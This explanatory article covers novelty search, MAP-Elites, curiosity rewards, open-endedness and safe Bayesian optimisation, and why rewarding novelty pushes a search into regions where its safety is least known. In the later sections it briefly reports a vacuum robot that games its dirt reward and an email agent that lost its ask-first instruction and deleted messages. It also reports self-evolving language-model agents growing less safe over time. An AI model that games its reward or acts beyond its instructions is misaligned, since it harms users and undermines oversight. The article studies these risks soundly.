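# Novelty-seeking search and staying in known-safe regions

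## What are novelty-seeking search and a known-safe region?

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions by trial and error, loosely imitating biological evolution. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as robot controllers or antenna designs, makes randomly altered copies of some of them, tests how each copy behaves, and uses the results to choose parents for the next round. Most such algorithms choose parents by fitness, a score for progress towards a goal. Novelty-seeking search uses a novelty score alongside fitness or instead of it. A candidate gets a high novelty score if it behaves differently from earlier candidates, whether or not it is useful.

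Testing a candidate can do damage, as when a bad controller breaks the robot it runs on. Engineers who optimise under that kind of risk try to stay inside a known-safe region, the set of candidates that current evidence shows, to a stated level of confidence, are safe to try. That evidence comes mostly from earlier trials, but novelty-seeking search rewards candidates that differ from those already tried. How far one search can both seek novelty and stay in the known-safe region is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the methods used for each.

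### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008) first described novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and their longer paper *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) set out the version that most later work builds on. The designer first decides what counts as behaving differently by choosing a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did when it ran. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor can be just the x and y coordinates of where the robot stopped. Two robots that stop in the same place then count as behaving the same, even if their control programs are quite different. Because there are far fewer places to stop than possible programs, this grouping keeps novelty search from becoming an enumeration of every program.

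A badly chosen descriptor can ruin the search. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. A robot could produce every value of that descriptor by spinning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

In the version of novelty-seeking search that Doncieux and colleagues ran on a maze, each generation starts from 100 candidates and produces 200 mutated offspring. The algorithm runs them all, records their descriptors, and gives each one a novelty score. It keeps the 100 most novel as the next population and copies some of the offspring into an archive, the stored record of where the search has been. Lehman and Stanley's own rule is to archive any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold.

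The novelty score is the mean distance from a candidate x to its k nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and the archive:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours, and dist measures how far apart two descriptors lie. Doncieux and colleagues set k to 15 in their maze. As a smaller example, take k = 2 and suppose that earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). A new robot stops at (2, 0). Its two nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 2, so it scores 1.5. Another stops at (0, 5), where the nearest two lie at distances 4 and 5, so it scores 4.5. The algorithm selects the robot at (0, 5) because it scores higher, and stores it. If a later robot stops at (0, 6), its nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 5, so it scores 3. Without the stored robot it would have scored 5.5. As the archive fills, robots that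 stop near stored ones score lower, which pushes the search towards new places.

The formula has no term for a goal or for harm. Computing it also requires a descriptor, which the algorithm can get only by running the candidate. Lehman and Stanley point out that nobody knows beforehand how to build a candidate that will land in an empty part of the behaviour space, just as nobody knows beforehand how to build one that solves the problem.

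### Stepping stones and the deceptive maze

The argument for ignoring a goal in order to reach it is based on stepping stones, intermediate solutions that may have no value in themselves but can lead to a valuable one. Lehman and Stanley illustrate it with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the victim pulls both fingers outward. To escape, the victim must first push the fingers together, but a score for how far apart the fingers are would penalize this necessary move. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score leads a reasonable algorithm away from the solution, and they suspect that this is more likely the more ambitious the goal is.

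Lehman and Stanley's main test used a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measured the robot's distance to walls, four showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into movement. The fitness score was higher the closer the robot stopped to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the hard version of the maze, several dead ends run close to the goal, and the true route passes through places where fitness is much lower. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with selection by novelty, by fitness, and at random.

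| Maze | Solved with novelty | Solved with fitness | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not reported |

On the hard maze, selecting by fitness did no better than selecting at random, so the fitness score was no useful guide there. On the medium maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations (runs of a single candidate) on average and fitness-based search about 56,000. The results show that ignoring the goal can beat pursuing it by a wide margin, but Lehman and Stanley built these mazes to be deceptive, and the results don't show how often real problems are deceptive in the same way.

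When two of the maze's outer walls were removed, robots could wander into empty space, where every stopping place was new but none helped the search find a way through the maze. Novelty search nearly always failed. The walls had made new stopping places harder to reach, so limiting what candidates can do may help this kind of search. A safety constraint could help in the same way, or it could rule out candidates the search needs as intermediate steps, depending on the problem.

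The choice of descriptor mattered too. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its fitness value alone, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats all stopping places at the same distance from the goal as identical, even on opposite sides of the maze, so the search can overlook a useful intermediate position because it scores the same as a dead end. A coarse record of position did much less harm. When the descriptor was only the robot's final square on a four-by-four grid, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze.

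### MAP-Elites and its measures

Novelty search as described so far keeps candidates that are different, even if they perform badly. Quality-diversity (QD) search looks for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and each perform well compared with similar candidates. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it using robot design. The user picks a performance score, such as speed, and a few features that make up the descriptor, such as height, weight and energy use. The algorithm divides each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and looks for the fastest robot in every cell, such as the fastest tall, heavy, efficient robot or the fastest tall, light, efficient one.

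It starts by placing a batch of random designs in the grid. Then it repeats the following steps until time or money runs out:

1. Select a filled cell at random and take the design stored there.
2. Mutate a copy of it, or combine it with another stored design.
3. Evaluate the copy, to obtain its performance and its features.
4. Place it in the cell that matches its features, if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the current occupant, which the algorithm then discards.

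The archive is the grid of surviving designs, called elites. The search draws parents from it throughout and returns it as the final result. A mediocre design in a remote cell has as many chances to reproduce as the best design, so the archive also stores stepping stones to other designs. Mouret and Clune note that a design in one cell often descends from a design in a very different cell.

Researchers judge such an archive by how good its members are and by how much of the grid they fill. Coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by the total number of cells. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) defines the QD-score as the sum of the performance scores of all elites, with empty cells counting as zero. If six cells of a ten-cell grid hold elites that score 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, coverage is 60 per cent and the QD-score is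 30. Adding an elite that scores 2 to an empty cell raises the QD-score to 32 and coverage to 70 per cent. Improving the best elite from 9 to 11 instead also raises the QD-score to 32 but leaves coverage at 60 per cent. Both measures are still in use. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), for example, reports coverage over grids of 512 and 1,024 cells.

Full coverage may be impossible. Mouret and Clune say a cell can be empty either because no design with those features can exist or because one exists and the search has missed it. Under safety constraints, a cell can also be empty because the designer has ruled it out. Coverage doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a cautious search can score lower because it followed the designer's constraints.

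An elite's score is also only as reliable as the run that produced it. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe a walking robot with a noisy speed sensor. One glitch can give a slow controller a high enough score to displace a better one, and such lucky candidates accumulate because the algorithm keeps whatever scored highest. To correct this, they use a quarter of each generation's evaluations to rerun stored elites.

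### Curiosity and open-endedness

A related idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. When the task rarely gives a reward, designers add one based on the agent's own predictions. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict what the agent would observe after each action, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the squared prediction error, so that it would seek out places where the model predicts badly. With only this reward, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

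An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward from a television showing random static without learning anything, because the static is impossible to predict. Pathak and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model predict only features of the scene related to the agent's actions, which excludes things like leaves moving in the wind. The fix fails when the agent can cause the noise itself, for instance with a remote control.

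Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, therefore changed the reward. They trained five models on different samples of the same experience and rewarded the agent for variance among the models' predictions. Suppose an agent flips a coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After enough flips, all five models predict 0.5. Each flip still differs from that prediction by 0.5, so a reward for prediction error would continue, but the reward for disagreement falls to zero because the predictions are the same. In places the agent has never visited, the models have no data to learn from, so their predictions vary and the reward is high.

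Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more, but the uncertainty due to the coin's randomness remains however many flips the agent records. Disagreement roughly measures epistemic uncertainty, so an agent that maximises disagreement heads for the places it has the least evidence about.

Novelty search and curiosity can both run dry once they have visited everything within reach. Open-ended search is meant to keep going. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the property from the standpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts (designs, programs, strategies) and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error about artefact number T after seeing the first t artefacts, and E for the average over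 chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both of these conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer knows at time t, less predictable artefacts are still to come.
- Learnability: for every T, and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

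Television static soon stops being novel, because once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise, it gets no less predictable. Switching repeatedly between arbitrary, unrelated channels produces novelty, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. Many systems are open-ended only for a time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the game-playing agent AdA stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

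Learnability helps anyone who has to vet what such a system produces, because experience with past artefacts helps with future ones. But the novelty condition means that if a model is frozen at any date, the system will keep producing artefacts that the model predicts worse than earlier ones. The people vetting them would therefore have to keep learning for as long as the system runs.

### Constraints and the known-safe region

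A constraint is a requirement that a candidate must meet whatever its score. Candidates that meet it are feasible, and the rest are infeasible. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) made standard a setting in which some measurable quantity f(x) must stay at or above a threshold h for every candidate the search tries, as well as for the one it finally recommends. Its examples include the comfort of patients in medical applications and control settings that could damage a robot. Because f is unknown, the direct way to find out whether a candidate is feasible is to try it, but trying an infeasible candidate violates the constraint.

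These methods get around the difficulty by starting from a safe seed, one or more candidates known to satisfy the constraint before the search begins. For a robot, the seed might be the cautious settings its engineers already use. Measurements at the seed give some information about f at similar settings, and a statistical model quantifies how much.

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It takes a handful of measurements and returns, for every candidate including those nobody has tried, a prediction μ(x) and an error bar σ(x), the standard deviation. It does this by treating the unknown values at different points as random quantities with a joint bell-shaped distribution, usually one in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Close to a measurement the error bar is narrow, and it widens with distance, so it tracks epistemic uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the error bar from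 the prediction gives the lower confidence bound:

lower bound = μ(x) − β · σ(x)

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and the multiplier β sets how pessimistic it is. The illustrations in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) use a band of two standard deviations on each side of the prediction. *Better safe than sorry* (2016) sets its width parameter to 3 for high safety.

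In the simplest version, the known-safe region is the set of candidates whose lower bound is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and β is 2. A candidate close to the seed has a prediction of 14 and an error bar of 1.5, so its lower bound is 14 − 2 × 1.5 = 11 and the search may try it. A candidate further away has a better prediction, 16, but an error bar of 4, so its lower bound is 8 and the search may not try it. If β were 3, the nearby candidate's lower bound would be 9.5, and it would fall outside the region too.

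A candidate is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, but it belongs to the known-safe region only if the evidence so far supports that. The distant candidate in the example may be harmless even though it is outside the region. A candidate inside the region can also violate the constraint. The probability of this is small if the model's assumptions hold, and larger if f changes more abruptly than the model allows for. Each new measurement narrows the error bars around it, which can let the region grow. The region needs a starting point, so *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists a non-empty safe seed among the method's assumptions.

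## Why does rewarding novelty lead to where safety is least known?

The farther a new candidate lies from past trials, the higher its novelty score and, if the safety model is a Gaussian process, the wider the error bar on its predicted safety. Novelty search therefore favours distant candidates. A method that keeps to the known-safe region subtracts the error bar from the predicted safety, so the same distance lowers the candidate's safety estimate. The two methods conflict even if both work as designed and novelty search doesn't reward danger itself.

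### An example with one measurement

Suppose a robot controller has one adjustable setting, x, and an engineer has tested it once, at x = 0. The test gave a safety margin of exactly 1.0, and any margin above 0 means the robot came to no harm. To predict the margin at other settings, the engineer uses a Gaussian process with these assumptions:

- Far from any data, the model predicts a margin of 0 (the prior mean) with an error bar of 1.
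- The margins at two settings a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2). This rule is the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1. The correlation is strong at distances well below 1 and almost gone by 3.

At distance d from the test, the model then gives:

predicted margin = exp(−d²/2)

error bar = √(1 − exp(−d²))

For a simple comparison, we can use the setting itself as the behaviour descriptor and keep only the tested setting in the archive. A candidate's novelty is then its distance from the tested setting.

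| Distance (and novelty) | Predicted margin | Error bar | Lower bound, β = 1 | Lower bound, β = 2 | Chance of harm under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.06 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 | −0.98 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | −0.86 | −1.85 | 45% |

Offered these three candidates, novelty search picks the one at distance 2. The cautious rule with β = 1 allows only the one at 0.5, and with β = 2 it allows none of them. Setting the lower bound to zero and solving for d shows where certification ends:

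d = √ln(1 + 1/β²)

The limit is about 0.83 for one standard deviation, 0.47 for two and 0.32 for three. Novelty keeps rising past all three. New measurements inside the known-safe region can move its edge outwards, but novelty search does not reward waiting for them.

If the search runs the candidate at distance 2, the error bar there drops to zero, and so does the novelty of that setting once it is in the archive. The trial provides the missing information, but the cautious rule forbids running it.

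The example depends heavily on the prior mean. The chance of harm approaches 50 per cent far from the data only because the engineer assumed a margin of 0 there. If the engineer had good grounds for a prior mean of 3, the lower bound would stay above zero at every distance, even with β = 2, and novelty search could go anywhere without leaving the certified region. So seeking novelty conflicts with staying in known-safe regions only if nobody has good reason to expect unfamiliar candidates to be safe.

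### The same bonus, added or subtracted

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used the same measure of unfamiliarity both to seek novelty and to avoid it. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and can't try anything out, so it should avoid actions whose effects the record doesn't cover. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtracted from the reward the bonus that other researchers add to encourage exploration.

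One simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given situation. Suppose two actions each bring a reward of 1, and the agent has taken one 100 times and the other 4 times. Their bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5, which bring the totals to 1.1 and 1.5, so the agent prefers the action it has taken less often. If the bonuses were subtracted instead, the totals would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent would prefer the more common action.

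An agent of this kind values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action it could take next. In offline learning, the immediate reward always belongs to a recorded action, for which the bonus is close to zero, so subtracting the bonus from that reward has almost no effect. The agent chooses the next action itself, and that action may not be in the record. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus from the next action's estimated value. Their agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

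Other measures have also served as both reward and penalty. Pathak and colleagues used disagreement among several models as a curiosity reward, and *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) describes offline methods that use it as a penalty. Novelty search can also use a prediction error instead of distances to an archive of stored behaviours. *BR-NS* (2021) scores a candidate by the distance between the outputs of two neural networks, one fixed at random and the other trainable.

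A novelty signal that works for exploration may still be poor at warning a cautious agent about unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues first considered random network distillation, in which a network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network and its prediction error serves as the bonus. It did badly in their experiments, apparently because it didn't separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones sharply enough. When the error for an unfamiliar action is too low, an exploring agent misses an opportunity, but a cautious agent treats the action as familiar.

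### Why indirect steering weakens control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, make a broader argument about what happens when a designer gives up rewarding the result directly. They separate three levels at which a search can depart from what its designer intended:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter actually wants. It normally includes not causing harm, even if nobody writes that down.
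- The explicit incentives are whatever the algorithm in fact rewards.
- The agent incentives are the drives of the agents that the search produces, where those agents can themselves learn.

In directed search, designers almost always base the reward directly on what they want. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Such a reward can still produce unwanted behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt again. In open-ended search, the designer rewards something else, such as novelty or survival, on the hypothesis that this will eventually lead to the wanted result.

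Their case study is biological evolution, which explicitly rewarded survival and reproduction. These have no obvious connection with intelligence, yet evolution produced human intelligence. Humans don't pursue reproduction as such. They have desires, such as hunger, that served reproduction in their ancestors' environment, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

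A safety requirement can therefore be lost between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, or between the incentive and the product. If the incentive is only a novelty score, the requirement is lost at the first step, because the score doesn't measure harm. The designer can change the incentives or the environment, but those changes affect the product only through many rounds of selection. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this position to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

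It is unclear how much control the designer loses. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the breeding of tame foxes within 30 generations as a sign that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. They also cite cane toads, which people released in Australia to solve another problem and which caused ecological havoc without solving it. The foxes are weak evidence that novelty-seeking search can be steered, because the breeders selected directly for tameness. Ecoffet and colleagues call much of the evidence inconclusive. They also don't treat every departure from the explicit incentive as a failure, since much of what people value, such as justice or creativity, came from humans pursuing something other than reproduction.

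### Why approval at one time may not last

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI agents, express the problem in terms of what an observer knows at a given time. They build on the observer-based definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. Write M_t for the observer's state of knowledge after t artefacts and h(A) for the harm that an artefact A does, which is zero or more. The estimated risk of a future artefact is the harm the observer expects from it:

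R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

The observer accepts the artefact if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if there are moments t < t′ < t* such that:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Both risks use the knowledge available at time t. Suppose an accident counts as 100 units of harm, anything else counts as 0, and the risk threshold is 1. In January an inspector gives February's artefact a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an accident, so its risk is 0.5 and it passes. The inspector gives December's artefact a 3 per cent chance, so its risk is 3 and it fails. If a company took the approval of February's artefact as approval of the whole system, it would later release December's artefact even though the inspector's estimate put it above the threshold.

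The worry is natural because the novelty condition guarantees that an observer who stops learning will meet later artefacts that are harder to predict, but the condition doesn't involve harm. A system could compose melodies that surprise listeners for ever without hurting anyone, so h would always be zero and no certificate would fail. Sheth and colleagues define alignment with human values in a parallel way and note that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Neither does risk as they define it. Their formula defines a failure, but whether one occurs depends on how much harm the unpredicted artefacts can do. If the system runs where even the worst artefact can do no more harm than ε, the risk stays below the threshold however surprising the artefacts are.

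There is some evidence that safety declines in systems that keep changing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports tests on language-model agents that store experience from past tasks and reuse it. In a simulated household, the testers measured the success rate of attacks on the agents every 20 steps. It rose sharply early on and then stayed high, and none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. An evaluation made only at the start would have been out of date early in the run.

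However, these agents weren't seeking novelty. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers several hypotheses about what causes this kind of drift, including safety training that wears off easily, too much trust in unchecked information, and a growing focus on the goal at the expense of constraints. One of the incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite fits the last hypothesis fairly well. An agent with access to a user's email lost an instruction to ask before acting when its software compressed its working memory, and it continued its task by deleting messages. These cases support the claim that approval can go out of date, but they don't show that rewarding novelty makes this happen sooner.

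### Unfamiliar candidates and dangerous ones

A common safeguard for machine-learning systems flags inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, and argues that a monitor should detect inputs outside that scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains, in a study of vision-based aircraft landing, that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to whether an input is out of scope. A model can succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it. Similarly, the candidate at distance 2 in the example may well be harmless, and one at distance 0.1 could be harmful if the true margin changes more abruptly than the kernel assumes.

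Doncieux and colleagues cite earlier work showing that novelty search tends towards uniform sampling of the behaviour space, so it reaches hazardous regions without targeting them. If 5 per cent of the space is hazardous, perfectly uniform sampling would put about 500 of 10,000 evaluations there. Those evaluations do no harm in a simulator, but each could cause an accident on a physical robot.

Novelty and uncertainty can also diverge because the two distances measure different things. The example used one number, x, for both, but in practice novelty depends on a behaviour descriptor the designer chose. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that the resulting exploration rests on the practitioner's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley's maze descriptor ignores the robot's route, so two robots that stopped at the same point would count as identical even if one scraped along every wall and the other touched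 nothing. A robot that stopped in an unvisited patch of open floor would count as highly novel, although stopping there is safe.

The designer could try to fix this by adding a measure of hazard to the descriptor, such as the greatest force in any collision, which the search otherwise ignores. A longer descriptor doesn't necessarily hurt the search. When Lehman and Stanley used a descriptor of 400 numbers, made by sampling the robot's position 200 times during each run, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as it had with a shorter descriptor. But once collision force is in the descriptor, a robot that hits a wall harder than any robot before it earns a high novelty score, so the search explores the full range of forces. The designer needs a separate constraint to prevent hard collisions.

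A worse failure is possible if the safety model's error bar doesn't widen with distance from the training data. A Gaussian process with the usual kernels widens it automatically, but many neural networks don't. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that an ordinary deep classifier bases its confidence on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not from the training data. If such a network classifies candidates as safe or unsafe, a candidate unlike anything in the data can lie far on the safe side of the boundary and be classified as safe with high confidence. A novelty-seeking search would keep producing such candidates, and the safety model would accept them.

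Engineers can test for this. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) measures the fraction of sampled directions in which a model's uncertainty rises with distance from the nearest training point. For a model that screens the output of novelty search, that fraction may matter more than accuracy on familiar cases.

### Search for a goal also leaves the known region

An agent that seeks only high reward can also end up in unfamiliar territory. Rezaeifar and colleagues explain that in offline learning, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, but its estimates for actions outside the record can be badly wrong. Suppose three unrecorded actions are all worth 1, and the agent estimates them at 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9. It picks the third because that estimate is too high. An agent that can act in the world will try the action, find that it is worth only 1 and correct the estimate. Goal-driven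 learning therefore also relies on trying unfamiliar actions.

Even small changes to a trusted controller can lead it into unfamiliar states. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a method that starts with demonstrations from a working controller, such as one that keeps a helicopter hovering in wind, and adds a little noise to the controller's actions to improve on them. Some of the new trajectories lead into states that no demonstration covered. The method needs a risk function to detect these states, and it then hands control back to the original controller.

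Lehman and Stanley's discussion of a two-legged robot illustrates both kinds of search. Early in evolution, nearly every controller falls over. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, while a fitness function based on distance may reward the robot that falls furthest. A physical robot would be damaged under either.

Fitness-based search and novelty search differ later in the run. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the stopping places clustered around dead ends under fitness-based search but spread fairly evenly through the maze under novelty search. A search that settles down produces many trials similar to earlier ones, so evidence about them accumulates even if the solutions are poor. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) notes that a curious agent also ends up mostly pursuing its task once little uncertainty is left to reward. Open-ended search keeps producing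 candidates with little evidence about them for as long as it succeeds.

A penalty for unfamiliarity also affects goal-driven and novelty-seeking agents differently. When Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract a novelty bonus from a goal-driven agent's estimates, the agent still has its goal to pursue. If the bonus is an agent's only reward, subtracting it leaves no reward. A designer who wants both novelty and caution therefore has to use uncertainty as a reward in one place and as a limit in another.

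In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) did this with an agent that learns a model of how its environment responds to its actions. The agent considers only policies (rules for choosing actions) whose expected penalty for unsafe behaviour stays within a limit even under the worst model compatible with the data. Among those, it chooses the one it expects to lead through the states where its model is most uncertain. The researchers tested the agent on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each, and it incurred no safety penalties while learning. A version that kept the reward for uncertainty but planned with the model's average prediction instead of the worst case violated the safety limits, as did an existing exploration algorithm with no safety rule. This is fairly direct evidence that seeking uncertainty causes violations unless something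 restrains it, though only from small simulated problems. The cautious version also ended with a lower reward than the other two. On harder tasks, where the agent learned from camera images, the researchers first let it collect data for 200,000 steps without penalizing unsafe behaviour, because they considered it impractical to keep an untrained neural network safe without prior knowledge.

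## Must the search be safe, or only what it delivers?

As and colleagues counted safety penalties while their agent was still learning. Some designers care about harm at that stage, and others only about how the finished product behaves. Safety during search depends on whether the evaluations made along the way cause harm. Safety of the archive depends on whether the solutions that the search finally keeps are safe to use. A search for ways of walking on a legged robot can succeed or fail at each separately:

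| | Archive safe to use | Archive unsafe to use |
|---|---|---|
| No harm during search | The search runs in simulation, and its gaits also work on the real robot | The search runs in simulation, and its gaits make the real robot fall |
| Harm during search | The search breaks several legs on a real robot but keeps only gentle gaits | The search breaks several legs and keeps the fast gaits that broke them |

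The safety of a search and the safety of what it delivers need separate measurements because most of what a search tries never reaches the archive. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), MAP-Elites ran 20 million evaluations of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot and ended with about 13,000 elites. Fewer than one evaluation in a thousand produced a gait in the final archive, so inspecting the archive would reveal almost nothing about the other trials.

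### When a trial can do harm

A fall in simulation wastes only computing time. On real hardware, each evaluation carries some risk, which accumulates over the search. If each trial has a one in a thousand chance of damaging the robot, a thousand trials have a 63 per cent chance of damaging it at least once. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020), which describes evolution on a four-legged robot with legs of adjustable length, notes that longer experiments bring a higher chance of sudden damage and more gradual wear, which affects the results. A gait may then score worse only because the robot tried it late in the experiment.

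Human supervision helps only partly. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018), the program pauses when the robot falls and waits for a person to intervene. This keeps false scores out of the record but doesn't prevent the fall. The same problem arises wherever trials act on the world. Trying out settings on a live web service affects the customers using it at that moment, and mixing chemicals in a laboratory can start a fire, regardless of what the search finally recommends.

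A simulation avoids these harms if it is isolated, meaning that nothing inside it can affect anything outside. It also needs to be faithful, meaning that its outcomes match real ones, because otherwise the archive may fail later. A simulator with the wrong physics still harms nobody while the search runs, as long as it is isolated. Even an accurate test could do harm at once if it runs evolved programs with open network access.

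If evaluation is harmless, the designer can let the search go anywhere and check only the result. Some constrained methods depend on harmless evaluation because they breed infeasible candidates in a separate population and deliberately evaluate them.

### Learning to crawl with a damaged body

Simulation is less help to a robot that has just broken in a way nobody foresaw. It has to find out by trial what its body can still do. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, started from an existing method for this situation, called Intelligent Trial and Error, which has two stages:

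1. Before the mission, MAP-Elites builds a map of varied behaviours in a simulation of the intact robot, and records how well each one performs.
2. After damage, the robot takes the most promising behaviour from the map and tries it. A Gaussian process models the difference between the map's predictions and the measured performance, so each trial also corrects the predictions for similar behaviours.

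The second stage is a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model chooses each trial based on earlier ones. It had helped a damaged six-legged robot find a new gait in about a dozen trials and less than two minutes. But nothing in the method stops a robot from trying dangerous behaviours. Simulation can't rule them out beforehand, since a gait that suits the intact robot may be harmful on the damaged one. Papaspyros and colleagues had in mind the iCub, a fragile humanoid that costs around 250,000 euros. They considered methods that start from a behaviour known to be safe, but such a behaviour is hard to identify when nobody knows what the damage is.

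Their safety-aware version changes both stages. The original descriptor for crawling had four numbers, the fraction of time that each arm and leg spent on the ground. They added a fifth, the sum of the forces at the points of contact, and obtained maps of about 1,500 behaviours each. Like collision force in a maze robot's descriptor, the extra number steers the search towards violent gaits as well as gentle ones. That would be reckless on hardware, but in simulation it shows which gaits are violent without putting a robot at risk.

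In the second stage, a separate Gaussian process predicts each safety measurement, starting from the values in the map. The robot then tries the behaviour with the highest expected constrained improvement:

ECI(x) = EI(x) · P(c₁(x) ≥ 0) · … · P(cₙ(x) ≥ 0)

EI(x) is the expected improvement, the average amount by which behaviour x would beat the best result so far, counting outcomes that don't beat it as zero. Each c is the safety margin for one constraint, and is negative if the behaviour breaks that constraint. The iCub experiment had one constraint, a limit on the total contact force.

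Suppose one gait has an expected improvement of 4 centimetres per second and a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and another has an expected improvement of 10 and a 30 per cent chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each gait gives scores of 3.6 and 3.0, so the robot tries the safer gait. If the second gait's expected improvement were 15, its score would be 4.5 and the robot would try it, although it would probably break the limit. The formula therefore discounts risky behaviours without forbidding them, whereas a method that stays in a known-safe region would exclude the second gait however large its expected improvement.

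Papaspyros and colleagues tested this on a simulated iCub that had to crawl as fast as possible with one of four kinds of damage:

- a locked shoulder joint
- a locked hip joint
- a locked shoulder joint and an angled elbow
- a locked hip joint, a locked shoulder joint and an angled elbow together

They made four maps independently and ran each algorithm 20 times on each map, for a total of 80 runs per algorithm for each kind of damage. Each run had 30 trials. They compared the constrained method with the original and with a version with two objectives, high speed and low contact force.

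| Treatment of safety | Median unsafe trials out of 30 | Gaits delivered |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 29 | Fast but mostly unsafe, including the best final ones |
| Second objective | More than 22 | A range of trade-offs, from which a user can choose a safe gait |
| Constraint | Fewer than 10, except 14 with the locked shoulder and angled elbow | Fast and safe |

With safety as a second objective, the robot can end up with a safe gait after trying many unsafe ones. A fast, violent gait is one end of the trade-off between speed and force, so the algorithm is likely to explore it. Unsafe trials are acceptable if only the final gait matters, but they could wreck a real iCub before it could use that gait.

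The constrained method found faster safe gaits than either alternative for all four kinds of damage, although the difference was not statistically significant for the locked shoulder with the angled elbow. It probably did better because it spent more of its 30 trials on safe gaits.

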